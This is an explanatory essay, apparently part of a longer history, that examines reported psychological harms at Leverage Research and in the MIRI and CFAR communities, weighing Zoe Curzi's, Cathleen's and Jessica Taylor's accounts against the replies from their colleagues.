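Anders traces his decision to a conversation in mid-2019 with one of the program's leaders, who seemed worn down and miserable. On 30 June he gathered the staff in a room at 454 where their photographs hung, grouped by team, and told them the organization no longer served its function. He cried as he took the photographs down. In July, Leverage announced on its website that its groups were "splitting off to run their own projects", according to a copy of the notice in *Where are Leverage Research staff now*, an EA Forum thread. Some former members kept working at 454 until the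 lease ended in early 2020.

### Zoe Curzi's essay

Zoe Curzi, a former researcher at Leverage, published the first detailed account by an insider, *My Experience with Leverage Research*, on Medium. It is more than 8,000 words long, and the EA Forum dates it to 13 October 2021. Curzi described months of "near constant terror at being mentally invaded". She said she had many of the symptoms on a list of after-effects of leaving a cult, as well as symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. For months, she prayed for hours on most nights to get rid of specific "demons" she felt she had picked up from other members. She wrote that if this sounded insane, "it's because it was", but also that the demons had real effects on her. Fear can cause physical symptoms and ruin sleep, so she could be right about the effects even if the demons did not exist.

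Curzi uses "rarity narrative" for a group's story that only its people or its leader can do what the world needs. Other witnesses described such a story at Leverage. A few weeks earlier, *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* had reported a belief within the group that it had the only plan that could work, and that nobody could save the world anywhere else. It also said that many members thought Anders was among the best theorists alive. The visitor from 2014 recalled that the group saw him as a "legendary theoriser" and had a plan for members to turn themselves into figures like Musk and take over the world.

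Heroic responsibility depends on the belief that nobody else will do the job, and a rarity narrative, the claim that a group is unique, supplies that belief. Leverage's claim to be unique depended on the quality of its theories, which outsiders couldn't judge because members had agreed not to publish them. For anyone who believed the claim, leaving would mean giving up on the world, and a colleague's panic attacks might seem acceptable given what was at stake.

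Not everyone at Leverage believed it. One former employee told Laurenson that Leverage was the most "diverse and heterogeneous" place they had encountered. When Alterman moved in, he wondered whether they were all acting out a grandiose dream. He later concluded that Leverage "was onto a bunch of things, and it was delusional".

Curzi also wrote about supervisors who debugged the people they managed, and about pressure not to speak about Leverage. The anonymous post supports both claims, describing "manager + therapist" trainers and secrecy agreements. An employee who disagrees with a manager can normally take the complaint elsewhere or keep quiet about it. But if the manager is also the employee's trainer and hears the complaint during a charting session, the manager can treat it as one more belief to fix, and already knows a good deal about the employee's fears.

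### Cathleen's defense

Cathleen, who published under her first name, had run much of Leverage's day-to-day operations. In December 2021 she posted *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things*, a long history of her years there. She wanted to explain why people had worked so hard on Leverage, rather than answer each claim about it, and asked readers to imagine 2,000 highly effective, benevolent people who could get along with one another. She argued against assuming that someone who works long hours and misses family gatherings for an ambitious project is a dupe. She also thought it would be odd for the leaders to have spent six years trying to brainwash people, succeeded after the seventh, and then shut everything down.

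Her essay is still some of the best evidence that Leverage harmed people, because she wanted to defend the organization. She wrote that colleagues she had supported began to judge her motives and limitations harshly, and she never found out why. Her trainers had apparently drawn unflattering conclusions about her mind, which they sometimes hinted at but never explained. She called the experience "deeply destabilizing". Only one other person from Leverage had checked on her since it dissolved. A commenter who knew her work confirmed that she had been responsible for a huge number of tasks, and was sad to learn how much overwork and conflict had hurt her.

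Cathleen also said that outsiders had been too quick to dismiss the research, and should have asked why so many smart people were putting money and time into it. Commenters replied that funders often back projects that are unlikely to succeed, and that the rationalist community had engaged with Connection Theory when it first appeared. One recalled Yudkowsky asking Anders what the theory predicted that mainstream cognitive science did not. By this commenter's account, Anders answered that it made no such general predictions, but that a detailed map of someone's beliefs allowed good predictions about that person. P. J. Eby, who had read widely in psychology and self-help, pointed out that anyone who collects that much information about a person can make good predictions about them, whether or not the theory is true. The objection is strong, and it also applies to the successes that members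 saw in their own charting.

In 2022 Anders published the results of an internal inquiry. It attributed many of the bad experiences to a "complex, emotionally intense, and unusual project with difficult social elements", and to the challenges of psychological self-improvement. Both factors were surely present, but the wording doesn't identify any decision someone should have made differently. Crotteau and Dama, who had taken part hoping to hold people accountable, told Laurenson that the inquiry "whitewashed" what had happened.

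### Laurenson's findings and her ties to the group

Curzi believed that at least one person at Leverage had experienced a "full-on psychic break", which Laurenson takes to mean a psychotic break. Laurenson contacted the person Curzi most likely had in mind, who denied having had one and said that people in the psychology program often communicated strangely at the time. The person's boss told Laurenson that they had seemed fine and done their job normally. Laurenson notes that no one has claimed that a professional diagnosed anyone at Leverage with a psychotic break, and she concludes that there is little evidence that any occurred.

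That conclusion is reasonable but not very firm. People don't always recognize their own psychosis, a boss has some reason to say that all was well, and a diagnosis would normally stay private. Friends can miss it too. A commenter on the anonymous post knew a man who said that God was talking to him through his cereal box, and a mutual friend thought he was speaking metaphorically. But the person Laurenson contacted is the best available witness, and Curzi's belief about a colleague's mental state is weaker evidence than her account of her own experience.

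Former colleagues disputed other parts of the essay. Some admitted using the word "séance" but thought Curzi had misrepresented the activity. One member of her working group respected her experience but said that many of her specifics were "diametrically opposed" to what happened. Others supported her and were grateful that she had spoken up. Curzi declined to comment for Laurenson's history, so it does not include a reply from her. The objections mostly concern what other people did and do not contradict her description of her own terror.

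Laurenson has several ties to Leverage beyond one friendship. She writes in *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'* (2026) that she socializes with many former members and briefly worked with Anders in 2021 on an unpaid project to help former members tell their stories. More recently, she earned a small amount from a coaching program that Crotteau and Barnett run. Crotteau and Dama have since married, and Laurenson gave a toast at their wedding. She also describes some of her own experiences in Leverage's terms, such as intention objects. New York Magazine had commissioned the history, but she withdrew it because she came to feel that any version published there would be subtly hostile to Leverage.

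She then accepted $35,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from Tallinn, one of Leverage's early funders. David Z. Morris, in *Crying Through the Walls* (2026), called the result "paid propaganda". Morris, who has written a hostile book about FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, also complained that she took Leverage's view of its own importance at face value. Laurenson replied that Tallinn had not approached her and, as far as she had been told, had no part in the grant.

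Her conflicts of interest are serious, but "propaganda" is a poor description of what she published. She reports the screaming, the rebuke, the failed inquiry and a secret office romance, and she let nobody in the story see a draft. Her biases also favor different sides. Her friendship with Dama and Crotteau gives her a reason to believe the people Leverage hurt most, while her spiritual interests make her more willing than most reporters to think the research had found something. Fact-checkers can confirm that a meeting took place and that a source stands by a quotation, but not her judgments about causes, which deserve more caution.

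### What caused the harm

Many of Leverage's staff had wanted to save the world from the start, and for several years they were mostly happy. The reports of emergencies, contagion and terror cluster in 2017 and 2018, after bodywork became a major part of the program. This timing suggests that the untrained therapy mattered a great deal, because if ambition alone had done the damage, the trouble should have started sooner. Many of the symptoms at Crotteau's meeting also followed sessions. Practitioners worked on people's fears without any training in what to do when somebody got worse. They didn't have good words for what was happening because, as Crotteau recalled, Connection Theory left emotion out.

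The setting seems to have mattered as well. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* reports that people outside Leverage who had done charting with a coach from Paradigm said it had helped them greatly. It also reports accounts from people who did a lot of charting inside Leverage and ended up with dissociation, a feeling of detachment from oneself, that was hard to reverse. These accounts are secondhand, and the insiders did far more charting, which could also explain the difference. Still, a client who goes home after an hour with a coach can think the session over, or complain about it, among people unconnected to the coach.

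Romantic relationships caused harm that had little to do with therapy or saving the world. In April 2018 an employee who was involved with Anders discovered that he was secretly seeing another colleague, with whom he practiced bodywork. Anders told Laurenson that this was "the worst thing I've done". Many members also believed that his romantic choices affected who got the organization's resources. Open relationships were common at Leverage and he was usually open about his, but an employee who is involved with their boss is in a weak position whether or not the relationship is secret. This kind of harm can happen at any workplace, but people at Leverage also lived in the same building and acted as one another's therapists.

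Everyone was under pressure over money. In *Leverage Research*, a critic who posted as throwaway (2018) calculated that Leverage spent $2.02 million from 2012 to 2016 and a sister institute another $310,000, together less than half a million dollars a year. By August 2018 the group had also used more than 100 person-years of work. The critic was also the visitor of 2014, so the two accounts aren't independent. Leverage had little to show funders for the money and work except its techniques and the people who used them. That gave Anders a reason to keep bodywork going when Crotteau wanted to slow it down.

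The wish to save the world helps to explain why the staff used these techniques on themselves so much. Laurenson writes that most of them hoped to work harder, accomplish bigger goals and get past the limits that kept them from changing the world. An ordinary client might stop charting once a fear of strangers has eased, but someone trying to become as capable as Musk has no obvious stopping point. World-saving also gave people a reason to tolerate bad management. The anonymous poster worried that people who think a project is one of the very few that could matter will excuse arrangements they would object to elsewhere, such as bosses dating subordinates. There is less direct testimony for this than for the harm from bodywork, and few of the people Laurenson quotes say they put up with anything because the world depended on it.

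Cathleen advised leaders to encourage people to pursue as many personal goals as possible outside the project, because the more of someone's plans depend on one organization, the higher the stakes of every conflict there. One commenter on her essay thought that a firm two-year limit on membership and "a little less 'heroic responsibility'" would have reduced many of Leverage's troubles to the level of those in a university dorm.

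Crotteau's decision to stay fits that phrase fairly well. She was not in charge, she had warned the others, and her boss had rebuked her for it, yet she still held herself responsible for what happened next. But she felt responsible for a few dozen people she knew and loved, and someone who wasn't trying to save the world might have stayed for the same reason. In 2024 neither she nor Dama felt fully recovered. His panic attacks were still so severe that he couldn't drive, and both felt that their colleagues had abandoned them.

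## What did Jessica Taylor report about MIRI and CFAR, and what did colleagues dispute?

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and spent much time around CFAR. In October 2021, within days of Curzi's essay about Leverage, she posted *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) on LessWrong. She had said little publicly about those years, largely out of fear, and Curzi's example made it easier to speak. She was also responding to the blogger Aella, who had credited established rationalist communities with "excellent norms" that prevent the kind of thing that happened at Leverage. Taylor argued that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR, in about the same years.

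Current and former employees of both organizations replied in the comments. Most of their objections were about how many other people had shared her experience and whether the comparison with Leverage was fair.

### Why she joined

Taylor had finished a master's degree at Stanford and had job offers from Google and MIRI. MIRI paid less, but she thought its work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, was probably much more important than anything she would do at Google. She knew some people worried MIRI was a "cult", since its members had an unusual ideology and believed the future depended on a small set of people that included many of them. That didn't bother her at the time. She was willing to accept that a rare kind of research mattered enormously if the most reasonable ideas implied it.

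She still counts some of her work at MIRI among the best she has done. It included contributions to logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, mentioned another of her ideas, the quantilizer, in his reply. A quantilizer is an AI that picks at random from the best few percent of its available actions. This makes it less likely to choose the highest-scoring action, which may exploit a mistake in how the designers specified the goal.

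Taylor found the research fun, "at least for a time", and met many of her friends through it. She had no trouble with overbooked calendars, and thought MIRI put less time pressure on people than Leverage did. She vaguely recalled that CFAR's staff were overworked around workshops, but wasn't sure. She wrote that she wasn't sad to have chosen MIRI over Google or academia, and had no reason to think either would have been better for her career or her intellectual well-being.

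People with a grudge seldom write passages like these, so the passages make her criticisms more credible. They also suggest that something other than long hours hurt her. Her account of what went wrong is mostly about what she came to believe.

### Shorter timelines and more secrecy

In early 2017 Taylor attended a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, in California. The previous year, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players. Another attendee commented on a "short timelines bug" that was going around. Timelines are estimates of how many years remain before AI matches or exceeds human abilities, and a prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that 5 to 15 years remained. According to Taylor, the leaders of MIRI and CFAR shortened their timelines too. One person told her he had noticed that his estimates only ever got shorter, so he had decided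 to make the whole change at once.

This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because someone who can predict which way their estimate will move should move it now. But estimates can also drift because everyone nearby is getting more worried. Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, thought this had happened widely among rationalists and effective altruists. Although he accepted key parts of the argument about timelines, he recalled in the comments on Taylor's essay that many people had noticed their "leaders" acting scared and then acted scared too, "like a herd". The range the researcher was promoting runs to 2032 and may turn out to be right, but people can believe a correct forecast for bad reasons.

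Taylor wrote that the shorter timelines sped up everything else, and that MIRI became very secretive. Many of her colleagues were working on secret projects, about which she learned almost nothing. Researchers were told not even to ask one another what they were working on, because anyone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They could instead describe their work to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects.

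Soares did not contest any of this in his reply. Someone in the thread below it defended MIRI against the charge of being an advocacy group by saying that it "basically hasn't said anything for the last 4 years".

A rule against asking is a sensible way to keep secrets, but it also prevents researchers from seeing whether anyone else is making progress, and they may easily conclude that nobody is. Taylor doesn't make this connection herself, though it would help explain what she came to believe about her own role.

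She also wanted to publish a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive. People discouraged her, saying that a real conversation among rationalists about the question would bring AI sooner and so make it more dangerous. Rationalists use the word "infohazard" for true information that might do harm if it spreads. Some technical ideas about AI are plausibly infohazards, since they could help somebody build it. A forecast of when it will arrive would help a builder much less, and by 2017 both DeepMind and OpenAI were already openly trying to create AI with general abilities. Taylor later published forecasting work that she says resembled the post, and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was.

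Taylor reported that people tried hard to convince her that AI was coming soon and that she endangered the world by talking openly about it, even in the abstract. She said one person in the community told her that if she doubted short timelines, she must think she was better at "meta-rationality" than Eliezer Yudkowsky. Meta-rationality is roughly the skill of judging how far to trust anyone's reasoning, including your own.

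Yudkowsky was appalled by this. He asked in the comments whether the person had been joking, and pointed out that the second half of a small book he had written argued against exactly this way of shutting people up. Taylor edited the essay to say that Yudkowsky would strongly disagree with the argument. Both thought the argument was bad, and nobody disputed that someone had made it. The speaker was one unnamed member of the community, so the incident is weak evidence about MIRI's policy, but it shows that someone could use Yudkowsky's standing as a reason to stop arguing, whether or not he wanted that.

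Yudkowsky added that he had put in far more effort than anyone could reasonably demand, that he couldn't prevent every wrong thought, and that his readers "are not my puppets". This is a sensible limit on one person's responsibility, but one that Harry rules out in his speech to Hermione.

Taylor also described an incident involving deference to leaders. One of her collaborators had been discussing the strengths and weaknesses of various people's thinking, including that of leaders at MIRI and CFAR. Taylor recalled that Anna Salamon, then head of CFAR, objected that this was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". As Taylor understood it, Salamon feared that people who didn't agree on who their leaders were would have trouble getting themselves to act. Salamon said years later that she had been worried about bias, because the criticism prompted only downvotes and no upvotes.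 Both remember the remark, but neither has a record that shows why Salamon made it.

### "Uniquely my job"

Taylor's essay comes closest to heroic responsibility in a short paragraph about her own thinking. She remembered taking on more and more mental "responsibility" over time. She saw ways in which other people weren't sufficient to solve the alignment problem and knew she had special skills, so she concluded that "it was uniquely my job to solve the problem". She wrote that this "ultimately broke down" and that Ben Hoffman's essay *Against responsibility* rang true to her.

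She came to believe that nobody else would do the job after she looked at the other candidates and found them inadequate. She does not say when, so this may have started before the timelines shortened.

It isn't clear how much of the belief came from MIRI. Taylor says MIRI "definitely" had what Curzi calls rarity narratives. She describes the task as working out a unified theory of values, decisions, knowledge and self-improvement before the rest of the world built human-level AI, which the leaders thought would probably take less than 20 years. People said MIRI could do this because its staff were "actually trying" and others weren't, a contrast Yudkowsky had drawn in *Trying to Try*. Several people also told her that the world would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky.

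All of this gives the group a special role, but not Taylor in particular. A researcher who believed it could have decided to help her colleagues with their parts of the problem. The step from "it has to be us" to "it has to be me" seems to have been partly her own, although a workplace where people couldn't discuss their projects would have made it easier.

Taylor doesn't think rarity narratives are always bad. Small groups sometimes change history, and she gives the early quantum physicists as an example. She has such a narrative about her own current work. But she thinks these narratives can make a group insular and press people to attempt, or pretend to attempt, things beyond their abilities. She wrote that she and Curzi had both experienced these effects.

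In the comments, a blogger called nostalgebraist, who knew parts of the community but had never been to the Bay Area, disputed the idea that only a few people could do the work. Research on a very hard problem is largely trying many approaches, most of which fail, and more people can try more of them, so it would be terrible news if only a tiny group could help. Nostalgebraist was surprised that rationalists accepted this so readily on little evidence. By 2017 the evidence was also weaker than in 2008, because DeepMind and OpenAI had begun hiring their own safety researchers.

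Nostalgebraist also described a pattern in which such groups turn to secret self-cultivation instead of research. Someone who had worked full-time at CFAR from 2014 to 2016 replied that this mostly didn't happen there. They said CFAR had hardly any research program to distort, since its staff spent their time planning and running workshops.

### The breakdown

During 2017 Taylor became intensely scrupulous. She was afraid to write anything even mildly critical of the community, and worried that she might be "destroying everything" by thinking along certain lines. She had paranoid fantasies that a MIRI executive would assassinate her. She now calls this a cognitive error and says that even then she would have bet strongly against it happening, though she feared other kinds of retaliation.

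Taylor had a psychotic break in October 2017 involving psychedelic drugs, which she had taken as part of trying to fix several deep mental problems at once. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, and then had months of severe depression. She had still not fully recovered in 2021. While psychotic, she believed that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed significant parts of the world. She was catatonic for several days, afraid that moving would harm the people around her.

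Taylor linked these beliefs to her job. She wrote that she had spent more than a year among people who encouraged her to take seriously the possibility that a blog post about forecasting could destroy the world. She asked whether it was any surprise that she came to believe she could destroy everything through "subtle mental movements".

The resemblance is striking, but delusions commonly take their content from a person's surroundings, whatever caused them. A devout person may have delusions about God without religion having caused the illness. Her testimony is therefore better evidence of what she feared than of why she became ill. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander and others offered a different explanation in the comments.

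### The plan to save the world

Taylor said that MIRI, like Leverage, had a "world-saving plan". She recalled Soares often saying that people needed a plan for making the entire future go well, and that they should work backwards from a world in which AI was no longer a danger. In her example, researchers would build a limited AI, which she calls a "genie", to do one narrow task. It would design extremely small machines that would make it possible to run a copy of a human mind on a computer. A small group including the copied person could then take over the world.

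Soares replied that he was sad her time at MIRI had ended badly and that he valued her research. He was uneasy about criticizing a former employee in public, because it might deter others from speaking up. He believed she was "truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalls them". But he recognized some of the conversations she described and felt she had misunderstood them.

He disputed two parts of Taylor's account of the plan. She wrote that he had said "we must" create a human emulation in this way, but he said he would have called it his "current best concrete idea". He hadn't been especially confident that it would work, but he thought a concrete plan was useful even if it was unlikely to succeed, and had written so at the time. He also said that by "we" he had meant humanity. He wanted every group building advanced AI to think about how its technology could end the period of greatest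 danger, and did not assume that MIRI would be the one to do it. He remembered trying to explain this to Taylor, and said that such miscommunications happened regularly in the period before she left.

Taylor thanked him and linked to his comment from the essay. She said she had offered the plan only as an example and hadn't meant that the small group had to be MIRI. Little disagreement remains, since both say that MIRI's director talked about ways a small team might use a powerful AI to remove the danger from all other AI, and that the plan in the essay was one possibility among others.

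If the director of a small organization that exists to prevent the end of the world tells the staff "we must," some of them will hear an assignment. Soares may have meant all of humanity by "we," and Taylor may have thought he meant the people in the room. They could have misunderstood each other this way without either being careless.

### Debugging by the boss

Taylor was more critical of CFAR about debugging. Curzi had reported that people at Leverage debugged those below them in the hierarchy and never those above. Taylor wrote that this was "also the case around MIRI and CFAR", and that Salamon did a lot of it. She quoted Hoffman's observation that every conversation with Salamon turned into Salamon debugging you. She had also heard that debugging got mixed up with discussions about conflicts between CFAR's staff, some of which could end with a person leaving. She pointed out that ordinary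 therapy also involves unequal power, but that therapists have a norm of treating strangers.

Taylor recalled asking a CFAR instructor in 2016 or 2017 whether the idea was to improve yourself psychologically until you became Elon Musk. The instructor said yes. After Salamon commented on this, Taylor added a note to the essay saying that some people did have such a plan, but that people who didn't want to change themselves were usually accepted.

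Salamon first responded that the essay spoke for her. She said that she wasn't writing on CFAR's behalf, and that the essay matched her experiences and observations and things she had heard from others. This upset several of her colleagues, and she later agreed that her comment had given many readers a false impression of how similar CFAR was to Leverage.

She stood by what she said about debugging. She could think of at least three people at CFAR who had a lot of it "sort of forced on them", as a visible expectation of the job or of their check-in meetings. They hadn't clearly complained, but she thought it was "clearly not okay in hindsight", and noted that therapists had long had ethical guidelines against such arrangements. She believed that many others had experienced little or no debugging, and that the problem was worse in CFAR's early years. She also recalled that one early, peripheral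 staff member had gone from CFAR into a mental institution. She thought how debugging and trial periods worked had plausibly contributed, along with work stress and other factors.

Salamon had reason to understate this, so her admission is stronger evidence than an outsider's account would be. One longtime employee said CFAR never had more than 10 or 11 staff at a time. Three people would be a large share of a team that size, though a smaller share of everyone who worked there over nine years.

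She also explained how she had gained so much influence. In conversation, she used to keep her opinions to herself and listen carefully to how the other person saw the world. Then she would bring up evidence against some of their assumptions, listen to their revised view, and do it again, without showing her own reasoning. People ended up deferring to her, which on some level she wanted. Short timelines could easily spread through an organization this way, because someone who has just given up their own view and can't see the reasons for the other person's has little to go on except that person's evident alarm.

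### PhoenixFriend's list

A commenter using the pseudonym PhoenixFriend, who had apparently worked at CFAR, posted a much harsher list of complaints. Two former CFAR employees then reviewed the list. One had worked there full-time from October 2015 to October 2018 and had run its main workshops for about two of those years. The other had worked there from 2016 to 2020.

PhoenixFriend wrote that junior staff could hardly avoid being debugged by the leaders, who could easily avoid being debugged themselves. The workshop director wasn't surprised by this account, but said it was more extreme than anything he had seen. He could remember fewer than five debugging sessions with less senior colleagues, and had pushed for none of them. The employee who stayed until 2020 called the claim false, or at least far too general. They estimated that they had a deep conversation with Salamon, or a lesson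 from her in some mental technique, about once every four months, and said they had sometimes debugged her in return. But they also admitted that early on they had deferred to her too much, and had made big changes of direction at her suggestion without really understanding why.

According to PhoenixFriend, Salamon sometimes described her method as "implanting an engine of desperation". Salamon was sure she had never put it that way, but she did talk about getting in touch with the "quiet desperation" that she thought people already had. She also led many people through an exercise in which they set their own conflicting beliefs about existential risk against each other. They often reacted strongly, as they felt for the first time that "we might all die". The two accounts differ on whether she created the desperation or uncovered it. In either case, the head of the organization was helping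 people, including some of her own employees, to feel desperate about the end of the world.

CFAR's staff also practiced circling, a group exercise in which people talk about what they are feeling and noticing about one another in the moment. PhoenixFriend said that sessions were compulsory and that junior staff had to make themselves vulnerable in front of leaders who might not have their interests at heart. The workshop director had a similar experience. He boycotted the sessions for several months after new employees joined without any introduction to them, and was then told that attending was part of the job. Salamon thought CFAR had been wrong to use circling at a series of workshops for computer scientists interested in AI risk, where some participants hoped to get hired. She thought something very bad can happen when people open up about their inner lives while believing they have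 to please somebody with power over them.

Colleagues flatly denied other items on the list. PhoenixFriend claimed that psychedelic use was common among CFAR's leaders and spread by imitation. Both people who went through the list said they had seen nothing of the kind, as did a third who had worked there from 2014 to 2016. They remembered psychedelics as one of the few subjects that staff were not supposed to discuss with workshop participants, and the employee who left in 2020 recalled Salamon speaking strongly against psychedelics. However, a former guest instructor who attended various CFAR retreats in 2014 and 2015 supported the claim, without giving details.

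PhoenixFriend also alleged that leaders used fairy tales and myths to control their colleagues, by giving them roles in a story and predicting their actions from the plot. The workshop director said this read as "outright false". Salamon also thought it was almost entirely false, though she could think of one sincere, over-the-top conversation that someone might reasonably describe that way.

The most serious claim was that at least four people who had worked "in some capacity" with CFAR or MIRI had had psychotic episodes, and that none of them belonged to the circle Alexander had blamed. The employee who left in 2020 knew of no past or present CFAR staff member who had had an episode during or after their time there. The workshop director pointed out that "in some capacity" was vague and might cover some 500 people, since CFAR used five or ten volunteers at a time, month after month. Taylor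 took the claim as confirmation that people keep such episodes private. That would explain why nobody else had heard of the four cases, but it would also make the claim impossible to check. Another commenter noted, correctly at the time, that no one had confirmed the cases.

The two careful replies disagree on several points. The workshop director thought that perhaps half of the list was accurate or at least believable. He agreed, for example, that some people at CFAR saw it as the only organization seriously trying to figure things out, and he had argued with a colleague who believed that Bay Area rationalists held a startling share of the world's ability to get things done. But he said PhoenixFriend's claim that staff drifted away from friends and family and looked down on outsiders matched "zero percent" of his experience. Taylor, though, said that she and others had grown distant from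 old friends and family.

Many of the denials amount to "I never saw that", which is weaker evidence than it seems because, as one commenter noted, people often behave better in front of those who would disapprove. The workshop director thought this was a fair point, and said that in an unrelated case a man had behaved well around him while mistreating others. He also acknowledged that his own position had been fairly secure, and said he could imagine a junior colleague feeling much more anxious. PhoenixFriend's testimony is also hard to weigh, because readers don't know when this person worked at CFAR or how typical the job was.

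Salamon was fairly sure she knew who PhoenixFriend was, and thought they had seen some real things that other people missed but had generalized too far from them. The first draft of her reply emphasized the points she agreed with. After a colleague warned her that people skimming it would think worse of CFAR than they should, she rewrote it to give more space to her disagreements.

### Two workplaces

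Taylor's essay usually treats MIRI and CFAR together. The workshop director, who had spent about three years at each, thought this was a serious mistake. He accepted that they were closely linked. Most of MIRI's staff had been to a CFAR workshop, and most had taken part in at least one of the debugging sessions that CFAR offered for a while. But he said that the two had different internal cultures, expectations of employees and ideas about what to keep secret, so someone who knew the atmosphere at one would not know what it was like to work at the other.

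A colleague from MIRI mostly agreed with the workshop director but thought he had exaggerated, since the MIRI and CFAR staffs had shared a lunch table. The director replied that most MIRI employees were almost never there.

His distinction helps sort the evidence. Nearly everything in the essay about secret research, forecasting and plans for the world concerns MIRI, where Taylor worked and saw events directly. Most of the evidence about debugging and circling concerns CFAR, which she visited often. No one has shown that a typical MIRI researcher faced both kinds of pressure. Taylor apparently did, because she worked at MIRI and spent much of her social life around CFAR.

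CFAR and MIRI were also more closely connected in some years than in others. One commenter guessed that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI, and Salamon said this was true in the last few years before the pandemic. That makes another of PhoenixFriend's complaints more plausible, that people at CFAR's social events couldn't tell whether they were at a party or a job interview. The workshop director hadn't felt this confusion himself, but he thought CFAR was perhaps ten times as likely as an ordinary startup to cause it.

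### How similar was Leverage?

Critics in the comments objected most strongly to the comparison with Leverage. One complained that Taylor's essay would be a tenth as long if it didn't rely on Curzi's, and that several of the parallels were weak. People leaving Leverage had signed an informal agreement not to speak badly of it, while Taylor had signed nothing and her nearest equivalent was that people had discouraged her from writing a blog post.

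The CFAR employee who left in 2020 told Salamon that what happened at Leverage was "substantially worse". He estimated that managers at Leverage had spent at least ten times as many hours debugging their subordinates as at CFAR. He said debugging was an established practice at Leverage that took up much of the day, while at CFAR it happened sometimes and was never central to the work. The worst case he knew of at CFAR had done less harm than what Curzi described. He had first written that Leverage was worse by "an order of magnitude", but withdrew the phrase because it sounded more rigorous than it was.

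Another of Salamon's colleagues added that, as far as he knew, no leader of MIRI or CFAR had slept with a subordinate, and that neither organization made its staff promise not to criticize it. He said CFAR had trained its workshop mentors at length to avoid causing psychological harm. Salamon agreed about the relationships and about how little CFAR controlled what its staff could say. But she thought he understated how many people the bad debugging had affected and how bad it sometimes was.

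She guessed that CFAR in its early years did about a tenth as much damage per person as the worst parts of Leverage did in 2018 and 2019. But she also believed that the average workplace does more than a tenth as much damage as Leverage did, so by her standard CFAR may have been no worse than an ordinary office. Another commenter found her view of ordinary offices extreme and unsupported. If that commenter is right, her figure of a tenth is hard to interpret, because it depends on the same sense of what counts as damage.

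Taylor thought Leverage had done better in letting its members talk openly about strange experiences, such as the feeling that another person had put something into their minds. Around MIRI and CFAR, she wrote, people who raised such ideas were told they were crazy, so they struggled alone and became more seriously ill. Isolation probably does make a frightening experience worse, but at Leverage, open discussion among people who shared the belief helped produce the months of fear about "intention objects". Taylor needed someone who would take her distress seriously without adopting her explanation of it, and neither setting reliably provided that.

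The employee who left in 2020 otherwise thought Leverage was worse, but he wrote that MIRI's story about its mission was more urgent because of MIRI's beliefs about timelines. He thought the overall pressure around the two might have been similar, though he wasn't close enough to either to be confident. If he is right, MIRI treated its staff much more gently than Leverage did but asked them to believe that the consequences of failure were at least as grave.

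The table shows where the main claims stood after these exchanges.

| Claim | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor described her experience truthfully, as she remembered it | Agreed | Soares said so, while correcting some details |
| MIRI became very secretive about its research | Agreed | Soares did not contest it, and others treated it as common knowledge |
| MIRI was committed to one plan for taking over the world | Disputed | Soares had little confidence in the plan, and Taylor said it was only an example |
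| People at MIRI and CFAR told rarity narratives | Partly agreed | Salamon and the workshop director recognized them at CFAR |
| Some CFAR staff had debugging more or less forced on them | Agreed | Salamon counted at least three people |
| Junior CFAR staff could hardly avoid debugging | Disputed | Two long-serving colleagues did not experience this |
| Psychedelic use was common among CFAR's leaders | Disputed | Three former staff saw no sign of it, and one frequent visitor supported the claim |
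| Four more people connected with MIRI or CFAR had psychotic episodes | Unresolved | Nobody else confirmed the cases |
| Most of what was bad at Leverage also happened around MIRI and CFAR | Disputed | CFAR staff, eventually including Salamon, judged Leverage much worse |
| Beliefs Taylor met at MIRI contributed to her breakdown | Unresolved | Her fears resembled the warnings she had heard, but drugs and other influences were also present |

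## What caused the breakdowns, and were there more than chance would produce?

Other people around MIRI and CFAR besides Jessica Taylor became seriously ill in the late 2010s. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* mentions at least three others in the immediate social circle who spent time in psychiatric institutions. One had worked at MIRI for a significant time, and another had worked with it more briefly. Taylor also described a man who had attended several CFAR events, became very paranoid, attacked a mental health worker, took her car and went to jail.

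People who knew the patients have blamed the ideas at MIRI, a circle of MIRI's critics, psychedelic drugs, lack of sleep, and the sort of person the community attracts. Several of these could have contributed to the same breakdown. For example, someone with an inherited risk of psychosis might get through a frightening job unharmed and then fall ill after three nights without sleep.

### The circle around Michael Vassar

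Michael Vassar ran the Singularity Institute years before it became MIRI, and later became one of its fiercest critics. Salamon was referring to him when she complained that someone was causing a colleague to "downvote" Yudkowsky in his head. In the comments on Taylor's essay, Scott Alexander argued that it had left out Vassar's role in the events it described.

According to Alexander, Taylor had belonged to a group around Vassar that saw ordinary society as hopelessly corrupt and thought people had to "jailbreak" themselves from it through tough conversations and, at least sometimes, a lot of psychedelics. Alexander wrote that this made people paranoid about MIRI and CFAR, and that the group mostly treated borderline psychosis as success and discouraged people with full psychosis from seeking treatment. He thought most, and perhaps all, of the people in Taylor's cluster of cases had been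 involved with this group or with another led by a blogger called Ziz. He admitted that he was biased as a psychiatrist and lacked hard evidence for some of these claims.

Taylor replied in December 2021 with a second essay, *Occupational Infohazards*. It reports that her first essay had a score above 200 before Alexander commented, and that by December the score had dropped to 61 while his comment stood at 382. LessWrong gives more weight to the votes of established users, so the scores don't show how many people voted each way, and few of the voters can have known what made anyone ill. But many readers evidently found his explanation convincing, or at least welcome.

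Alexander later talked to Vassar and added a partial correction. They agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017, all in one broad part of the community that included many trans women, many mathematically minded people and some people Vassar had influenced, though Vassar "may not have been a central member". Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that other people spread, which Vassar denied. That suspicion is much weaker than Alexander's original claim that Vassar and his friends were actively pushing people towards breakdown.

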